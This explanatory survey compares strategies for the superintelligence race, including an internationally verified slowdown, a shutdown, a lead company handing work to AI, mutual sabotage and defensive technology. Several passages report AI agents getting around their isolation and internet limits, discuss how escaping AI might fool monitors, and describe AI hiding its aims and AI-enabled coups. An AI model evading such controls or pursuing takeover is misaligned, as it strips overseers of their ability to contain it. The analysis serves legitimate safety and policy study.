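| Indefinite ban | Chips, research and perhaps chip factories | Waiting until people know how to build superintelligence safely |

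### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, uses a story to propose a long delay, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast of how the race to superintelligence could end in disaster, while Plan A is a recommendation. In the story, the American government makes good decisions throughout, and other countries act in their own interests and cheat when it suits them.

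*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* summarises a story in which AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. The American government wants to slow down but fears China would overtake it, so it proposes joint limits. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. For about six months in 2029, the two countries ban AI research that uses large amounts of computing power.

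They also take control of the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can track new ones. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres, and inspectors can trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect.

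In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek resume training better models, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raise together. Regulators want most of the improvement to come from more computing power, with few new algorithms (methods of building and training AI). One reason is that large models trained by familiar methods can still reason in text that people can read. Another is that algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, because a spy can memorise them.

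In the scenario, AI progress stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. These AI systems may not be fully trustworthy, so companies keep them in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need almost ten years to copy out a 300-terabyte model.

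One reader doubts that any regulations could contain so much intelligence: "A million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event". The Hugging Face attack partly supports this worry because the agents got around their isolation, but those agents all came from one company. Under Plan A, AI systems trying to escape would have to fool or recruit watchers from several rival developers.

Meanwhile, AI cures diseases and takes over most office work. Each citizen's annual share of the proceeds rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much slower progress, and even the sympathetic *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* finds this pace optimistic. The plan doesn't depend on the exact figures, but people must gain enough from slow progress to keep supporting the deal.

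A large part of the AI workforce spends these years on alignment. People use the first systems to build more trustworthy ones, then use those for harder research. Around 2040, they give aligned AI the final say over a few decisions that could destroy everything, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The AI systems build superintelligence only after this handover. Astral Codex Ten says they do it so soon afterward only for the sake of the story. If the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should wait.

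Kokotajlo thinks Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it happened, he thinks about a 15% risk of catastrophe would remain. He considers a loss of control more likely than not if the race continues, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Can rivals check each other?

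Plan A needs checks that work even when each side is trying to cheat. Computing power suits such checks partly because only a few companies have much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, and that monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one.

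Even if inspectors know where a chip is, they don't know what it is computing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes devices that record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then repeat some of the calculations on computers they trust and check whether the results match. If a country disguised 1% of its calculations and inspectors repeated 500 chosen at random, they would have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one that was disguised. It is harder to ensure that the devices record everything without revealing military or commercial secrets to the inspectors.

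This equipment is at an early stage. The hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot system, which runs on one rack of Nvidia chips, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Plan A assumes that a working version for whole data centres would take only a year or two. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

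The two countries would also have to decide who may see the research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | New training runs | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not the model weights | Yes | 67% |
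| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, partly censored | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors can't leave the site | Yes | 14% |
| Shut it all down | No large-scale research exists | No | Not applicable |

The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If everyone can study a company's argument that its model is safe, someone is more likely to find any mistakes. Companies would also have less reason to develop a dangerous technique that their rivals could copy at once. But publishing can also encourage research, because scientists like getting credit for discoveries. According to a reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, found this objection compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

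### Plan S and limits on chips

Plan S, for "shutdown", would extend the six-month ban of 2029 indefinitely. Governments would declare their computing power, and inspectors would visit the data centres. Plan S would be easier to verify than Plan A because nobody would need to read a rival's algorithms. The AI Futures Project told a critic that Plan S "might even be better".

The group still recommends Plan A because it expects any agreement to weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten compares such an agreement with nuclear treaties. The START agreements between the United States and Russia lasted decades but expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. If a ban collapsed before people had learned to build safe AI, the world would face the same race again.

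One reader would use a longer ban to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering, so that wiser people could decide what to do about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that a large improvement across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might build dangerous AI faster. Another reader expects the world to become more peaceful anyway. If the great powers of 2126 trust one another as much as France and Germany do now, they might restart AI development far more safely.

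That reader would go further than Plan S and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to repair a failed agreement. The AI Futures Project thought this could be as good as Plan A. The one disadvantage it saw was that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, might be very powerful in a world without them.

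A less drastic variant of Plan A would limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. One supporter thinks this could gain 15–30 years on its own. The case for it is that governments control physical objects better than ideas. The reader who wants to destroy the factories illustrates this with an imaginary Indian company that publishes a vague paper about its training data. The company's model seems slightly smarter than others, but the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it reacts, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The reader doubts that such regulation could slow progress in algorithms by more than half.

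### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe AI applications.

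The agreement needs to limit both training runs and research. A cap on training runs would weaken as training methods improved. A ban on research would be hard to enforce by itself, because a few scientists can work on an idea without any visible equipment.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. This suggests that members would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a shared danger and be prepared to act together against it.

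The biggest disagreement with Plan A is about what to do during the delay. Plan A relies on AI as capable as the best human experts to solve alignment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that building superhuman AI with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so the agreement it proposes would stop progress well before AI reaches expert level. The *Summary* acknowledges that the world would miss some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money.

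### Could better algorithms or secret projects defeat the limits?

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If better algorithms halve that number every year, 98 chips will be enough in ten years, and inspectors could never find every group of that size. If regulation slows research so that the number halves only every three years, training the model will still take almost 10,000 chips after ten years.

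A critic on LessWrong wants to ban researchers from publishing advances in AI, with penalties like those for revealing military secrets. Another commenter replied that about 90% of past progress in algorithms only helps people who have a lot of computing power. If that continues, a breakthrough that works on a small computer is possible but unlikely. Secrecy would also create a new problem, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other detecting it. The AI Futures Project is open to restrictions on publishing if the political will appears, but it fears that they would damage public debate about which systems are safe.

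A secret project would need chips as well as algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, even if a government had prepared well. In the group's model, the project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The group is also proposing the plan, and its 10% estimate depends on how much it thinks the project would learn from published research.

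Smugglers have already hidden large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* reports that American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 83,000 chips. However, those employees would only have had to get around export controls. A secret project under Plan A would also have to hide its electricity use and staff from foreign intelligence services for years, with few new chips to replace broken ones.

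### What if the deal collapses?

The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that the deal would fail or become much weaker by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the race would then restart in a more dangerous form, because Plan A keeps adding computing power while holding back algorithms. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040.

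The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and improve very fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. At those speeds, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also know of powerful algorithms that regulators had banned, and could start using them immediately.

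Whether this makes Plan A a bad bet depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. The table compares two imaginary people who both think the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing.

| | Risk with no deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if it collapses | Average risk with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 3% | 30% | 16.5% |
| Pessimist | 60% | 15% | 75% | 45% |

The optimist should reject the deal, and the pessimist should accept it even though a collapse would leave the world worse off than before.

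Plan A is meant to prevent this outcome by letting the United States and China destroy each other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them an encrypted message. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop sending the messages and bomb the data centres.

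Forethought doubts that China would attack American data centres. The United States would probably retaliate, so both countries would lose their data centres. They would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of both countries' industry.

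Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this is a mistake, governments can allow more chips later, but persuading companies to destroy chips they already have would be much harder. However, people may have to align unfamiliar systems earlier under this approach, including ones that no longer reason in readable text. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A, because it thinks AI progress will have to slow at some point.

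### Would governments agree?

All these proposals depend on leaders believing that superintelligence may be close and that losing control of it is a serious danger. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians don't connect AI safety with China. If politicians came to believe that AI companies were about to build superintelligence, they might simply take over the companies.

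Leaders who share the fear could still disagree about the terms. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind. China might also sign a deal mainly to slow America down, as a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested, while running a secret project.

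Supporters reply that governments do things in a crisis that sounded impossible a few months earlier. Before the Covid pandemic, few people would have predicted long lockdowns or trillions of dollars in payments to the public. This is a good reason to have a plan ready, but a crisis might not lead governments to adopt it, because a frightened government might race harder instead. Kokotajlo would start by regulating American companies and then invite China to join, which would let the United States make some progress before the two countries agreed.

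### Who would control the enforcers?

The power to shut down other people's AI projects could help a government monopolise AI and stage the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others check the results, so there is no single world regulator. Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, and the public can see almost all of their research. These safeguards against a monopoly depend on the two most powerful governments following rules that they could rewrite together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario never specifies how the partners would make decisions. China and the United States might disagree, for example, about whether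 a model was safe enough to raise the ceiling.

Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both chips and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China's larger industry might let it win the race, which Forethought thinks would probably lead to a single global dictator. It still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of dictatorship.

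The 2040 handover may be the hardest part of Plan A to reverse, because once AI systems have the final say over nuclear weapons, people can't easily take back control if the alignment research was wrong. This counts against Plan A by Convergence Analysis's test that an endgame should leave options open. A reader of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called a handover in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and preferred Plan S for that reason.

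### Signs of political will in 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. By December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of this work had resumed.

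Individual companies chose these pauses over their own safety problems, and each could end its pause when it wanted. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its business. They are much weaker evidence about a ten-year delay, during which investors would expect growth and rivals could catch up.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company promised to stay below a fixed level of capability. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

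President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. A few days later he signed a voluntary White House accord that does not require anyone to slow down.

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular discussion called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", or the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in China's version. The next exchange was due by November. The announcement committed the two governments to exchange information, which is far less than counting chips or admitting inspectors.

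Talks like these could still lead to an arms control agreement. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* predicts that a deal like Plan A would begin as a crude stopgap and improve as the two sides gained experience. Warning each other about escaped AI agents would be a modest start, since both countries would benefit from the warnings and neither would have to reveal its algorithms.

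## Could one leading company or country make the world safe?

If the United States and China never agree to slow down, safety may depend on whoever is ahead. In several strategies for this case, a careful developer reaches powerful AI first, uses its lead to make that AI safe, and then keeps everyone else from causing a disaster. This requires much less cooperation than a treaty, but the leader has to be far enough ahead and willing to give up most of its advantage.

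### Plan C: a careful company

The AI Futures Project published a roadmap alongside *AI 2040* for a leading company in a situation called Plan C. In Plan C, the company is willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. It can't stop for long, because a rival would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The roadmap is a rough draft that divides the company's work into four phases.

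| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | The company gets ready while AI is too weak to be a major existential danger by itself |
| Mitigation | AI speeds up the work of AI researchers about threefold | The company guards against AI that hides its aims, and gets as much safety research from AI as it can |
| Pause | AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research | The company stops making AI more capable and spends most of its lead on making it trustworthy |
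| After handoff | The company hands over to AI | AI systems build their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions |

The company waits until AI reaches a set level of capability before pausing, because its lead is more useful then. Suppose the lead is long enough for a six-month pause. If AI makes safety research twice as fast, the pause produces a year's worth of work. If the company waits until AI makes it ten times as fast, the pause produces five years' worth. Waiting even longer would probably add little, because people have to understand the research before they can rely on it, and they can't read any faster.

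The roadmap acknowledges that AI may be dangerous before it reaches this level. It would accept some extra risk early on to have more time when the stakes are highest. A company with an unusually large lead would have time to pause at both points.

### Handing over to AI

Handoff is the point at which people leave further AI development and its safety to AI systems. The argument for handoff is that once AI can do all the relevant work, it will work much faster than people can, while rivals are still catching up. The leading company therefore has to save some of its lead time for the AI systems to use.

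These first systems can have flaws, but they must be good enough to make their successors better. If each new generation had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that no later generation fixed, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be only 67%. If each generation instead found and repaired the flaws of the last, the danger would shrink over time. The plan depends on AI making these repairs, and the company would have to judge within a few months whether its AI was likely to do so.

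Rivals could still build dangerous AI after the handoff. The roadmap describes several ways to deal with them:

- The leader gives everyone its method for aligning AI. This works if the method is cheap enough for competitors to use.
- The leader stays ahead of everyone permanently, although safety measures may slow it down.
- Governments ban unsafe projects or require everyone to use the safe method.
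- The leader sabotages its rivals or takes over the world.

The company could also avoid a handoff by stopping, letting a rival overtake it and giving that rival its safety research, but the roadmap expresses doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. Another option is to copy human minds into computers so that people could think as fast as AI. The roadmap gives a guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, far longer than a Plan C company has.

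They warn that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their plan. They recommend the plan only for a company that has little time and whose rivals would be even more dangerous. They expect real companies to do worse, by increasing capabilities too quickly and keeping people nominally in charge after they can no longer follow events. Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks*, an earlier plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, likewise calls itself "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world".

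### Plan B: a national project

A government could gain more time than a company. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a Plan B in which the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.

Part of this time could come from ending the race between American companies. Suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of any Chinese company. If it pauses alone, it can stop for less than three months before it loses first place. If the government makes all the American companies pause, they can stop for nearly nine months. Extending that to three years would also require slowing China down by preventing theft, restricting its supply of chips or sabotaging its projects.

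*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how the US government could run such a project more safely. Officials would regularly check whether researchers were on track to control systems more intelligent than people. They would also plan from the start for the world after AGI, and stay able to abandon rapid development if the evidence no longer supported it. The last of these would be hard, because a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to beat China to AGI would be reluctant to conclude that nobody should build it.

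### The AI Leviathan

Even a three-year lead ends, so the leader needs a way to keep the world safe afterwards. Convergence Analysis calls one possibility an AI Leviathan, a name that recalls Thomas Hobbes's book about a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. It would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency backed by AI, with the power to stop anyone from building something that could destroy humanity. A leading country might impose it, or many countries might create it together.

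The case for a Leviathan is that better algorithms may eventually make limits on large data centres ineffective. If a laptop could run a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control every computer on Earth. Only a very capable authority could do that, or find a less intrusive way to stop the few people who meant harm.

The biggest problem with the Leviathan is deciding who can change its instructions. If nobody can, any mistake its builders make is permanent, but if somebody can, that person or group may misuse it. Suppose control passes to a new government every four years, and each has a 1% chance of using the Leviathan to stay in power forever. Over a century, the chance that one of them does so is 22%.

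### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would not wait for such a project to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

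They think China would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the United States could develop weapons that made even China's nuclear arsenal useless. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese one.

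Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried country would begin by spying on its rival. If the rival kept going, the worried country could move on to secret sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance. Moving the project underground would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

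Most AI projects would not be targets. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human involvement. A country might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the country could fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff less dangerous by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and accepting inspections. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. As AI makes both countries richer and relations improve, they could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. This ending resembles Plan A, but the countries would reach it through threats, before they trusted each other enough to sign a treaty.

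### Would the threat work?

Suppose a country values dominance at 100 points and an equal balance of power at 50. If a sabotaged bid for dominance would leave it with 20 points, it should hold back whenever the chance of sabotage is above 62.5%. But if sabotage would only return it to 50, it would have nothing to lose by trying, even if sabotage was 99% likely.

The second argument, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, is that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They add that threats could still push a determined country towards less risky methods. That would be useful, but it is a weaker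 result than deterrence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that countries would know when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, none of which looks like an act of war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that AI progress will reach a point where outsiders can detect and interrupt it before anyone builds an AI smarter than people.

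Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research is a usable red line, and that a threat can work even if the line is not exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people notice when the power grid fails, but companies already use AI in much of their research, and an outsider may not be able to tell when humans no longer make a difference to it.

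There might also be too little time to react. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that AI recursively improving itself could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. The longer timeline becomes less convincing as computing power grows, because the AI Futures Project estimates that more computing power would make an intelligence explosion much faster.

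A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression, which would make sabotage easier to justify as self-defence. But both countries would have to accept that justification before a crisis, or the one whose data centres were sabotaged might still retaliate.

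Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM is about stopping a project early, so it doesn't require a country to survive a first strike or even to know who attacked it. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers some of the criticisms, but it means a country has to attack first, based on what its spies believe, instead of waiting until somebody attacks, as it can under nuclear deterrence.

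Those beliefs would often be wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Suppose spies would notice 90% of real bids, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would correctly report 18 bids and wrongly report 49, so almost three-quarters of their warnings would be false. Inspections could reduce false alarms, which is a good argument for the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend and against relying on sabotage without it.

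Hendrycks and Khoja point out that escalation and poor intelligence would also be dangers in a race without MAIM. Their case is strongest if governments are already likely to attack a rival that is close to superintelligence, because clear rules would then be safer than improvised ones. It is weaker if governments would otherwise do nothing, because a doctrine of attacking could then start a war.

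### How large is the lead?

The leading American companies seem very close together, since GPT-5.5 took only weeks to match Claude Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025.

Outsiders can compare only the models they know about. The leading company and its rivals may each have much better models that they haven't announced. Still, these comparisons suggest that the leader is weeks ahead of the nearest American company and perhaps several months ahead of China. That is at the bottom of Plan C's range and well short of the one to three years in Plan B.

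Faster AI research would make a short lead more powerful without making it longer. If research sped up tenfold, a company three weeks ahead of its rival would lead by as much progress as now takes 30 weeks. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja don't think today's small gap rules out dominance. But if the company paused for three weeks, the rival would still catch up. The company's AI systems might do 30 weeks of safety research during the pause, but its staff would have only those three weeks to check it.

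A company also can't be sure how far ahead it is. Suppose its lead is equally likely to be one month or five. The average is three months, so a two-month pause may look safe, but there is a 50% chance that a rival would overtake it before the pause ended.

### Would a leader spend its lead?

OpenAI and Anthropic showed some willingness to stop in 2026, when they paused after security incidents. Stopping under Plan C would be harder because it would come when AI is most useful and most profitable, perhaps with no recent accident to persuade investors.

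Anthropic's pledge to pause no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead. Plan C likewise assumes that the leading company has a lead it can give up. But if the top companies stay within weeks of each other, none of them may ever consider its lead significant enough. A government could remove this excuse by making them all stop together, though the companies could then point to competition from China.

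### Does trying to win make the race worse?

A careful developer that joins a race may make the other developers hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if it stays out, 44% if it joins and loses, and 22% if it joins and wins, because its caution halves the risk. Joining then reduces the overall risk if its chance of winning is above 18%. If the risk would instead be 60% if it joins and loses, and 30% if it joins and wins, its chance of winning would have to be above 67%.

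A company that joins several competitors may be closer to the first case. A national project is probably closer to the second, because rivals would see it as a bid for military dominance whatever its leaders said about safety. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls the US-China race under Plan B "pretty terrible". The group still prefers Plan B to leaving companies unsupervised, because it thinks that without supervision at least one company would almost certainly rush ahead with misaligned AI.

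*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, held over four years. The people who ran the sessions found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Because players may take risks that real leaders would not, and the game's designers chose its rules, the sessions are better evidence of how a race could get out of control than of how often one would.

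A bid for dominance is also hard to undo. If cooperation fails, a country can start racing the next day, but after years of trying to get permanently ahead, it will find it much harder to persuade its rivals that it now wants to work together.

### Who would restrain the winner?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country with sole control of superintelligence could build a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. This danger exists even if the leading country or company starts with good intentions. A company following Plan C might secretly make its rivals' AI loyal to itself, or build its own army, because it believed those rivals would destroy the world. Either act would help it carry out the kind of AI-enabled coup described earlier, and a company that didn't hold this belief could still use it as a justification.

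As with any coup, the safeguards would have to be in place beforehand. For instance, a legislature, a court and several allied governments might all have to approve any use of AI against a competitor. This would slow the leader down, which could be disastrous if a rival was days from releasing something lethal. The leader could use that possibility to argue for an exception.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another way to spread power. Each citizen would hold a unique key to a share of the country's computing power, and only that person could activate the share or rent it out. People could then withhold their computing power as workers withhold their labour in a strike. This might also help with gradual disempowerment, but it would protect people only while the government couldn't bypass the keys or build data centres that didn't need them.

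Handoff adds another difficulty, because the AI systems would make the important decisions from then on. Their instructions might require them to respect elections and other countries' independence, but the leader's own staff would write those instructions, probably in a hurry and in secret. Outsiders would need to see the instructions and be able to object to them before the handoff.

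## Could strong defences make a world with many powerful AI developers safe?

Rivals may never agree on a treaty, and a single winner may abuse its power. A third approach accepts that dangerous AI abilities will spread and tries to ensure that protection spreads first. Many companies and countries would have powerful AI, but an attacker who used it would face well-patched software, clean indoor air and fast vaccines. This theory of victory depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. People can shift the balance by choosing what to invent first and how much to spend on putting it to use.

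### Changing the order of inventions

The idea of using strong defences to keep the peace is at least as old as China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave it a modern form called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. He doubted that governments could completely ban a profitable technology that needed no rare materials or large factories, and with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal.

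*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes several kinds of technology worth developing sooner. Defensive technology blocks a harm, as a vaccine does. Safety technology makes a risky technology less harmful. Substitute technology is used instead of the risky one, as solar panels can replace a coal plant.

The order in which technologies are invented matters. In *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Sandberg suggests that if people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He also reviews past bans and finds that they work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. AI is a mixed case because training an advanced model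 takes an enormous data centre, but the finished model is a file. Governments can therefore delay the first dangerous model more easily than they can stop copies of it, and defenders can use the delay to prepare.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a political programme in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his approach d/acc, for "defensive acceleration", and the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism*, he is uneasy about giving governments strong control of AI because rulers such as Stalin and Mao deliberately caused some of history's worst catastrophes.

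His later update, *d/acc* (2025), explains what goes wrong if people drop part of the programme. If they spread technology without favouring defence, they risk a catastrophe, or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. If they put defence under central control, they depend on an authority that may itself be the danger. If they try to slow all technology down, they lose its benefits and reward whoever cheats.

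### Software flaws

To fix a flaw in a program, its maker has to find it, then write and test a patch, which customers then have to install. An attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched machine. But the maker can search the code before selling the program, and one patch can protect millions of customers.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an AI model can find 90 of them. If the maker uses the model first and fixes all 90, attackers who later get the same model will find little that still works. If they get a newer model that can find 99, they have nine new ways in. The maker therefore needs access to each new model before attackers get it.

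Searching for vulnerabilities is fairly cheap for both attackers and defenders. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest hacking test cost $168, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. Installing patches costs defenders much more. If a hospital group spends $5 per machine to test and install a patch on 10,000 machines, it pays $50,000, about 300 times the cost of one run.

Customers are also slow to install patches. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack on 14 March 2017. The attack came 59 days later and still disrupted Britain's National Health Service, which had many unpatched machines. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

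### Pandemics

Someone who releases a virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to notice it and protect billions of people as infections multiply. If each infected person infects three others, 100 cases lead to almost 6 million new cases in the tenth round of infection.

Buterin imagines a virus in 2042 that fails to become a pandemic. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the virus in a breath or in a room. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Two months later the disease has disappeared.

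Partial measures can together stop an outbreak from growing. Suppose filters halve the number of people each case infects, from 3 to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that cut the infections they cause by 60%, each case infects 0.96 others on average. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases would then produce about 66 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Filters also work against a virus that nobody has seen before, whereas vaccine developers need to know which virus they are targeting.

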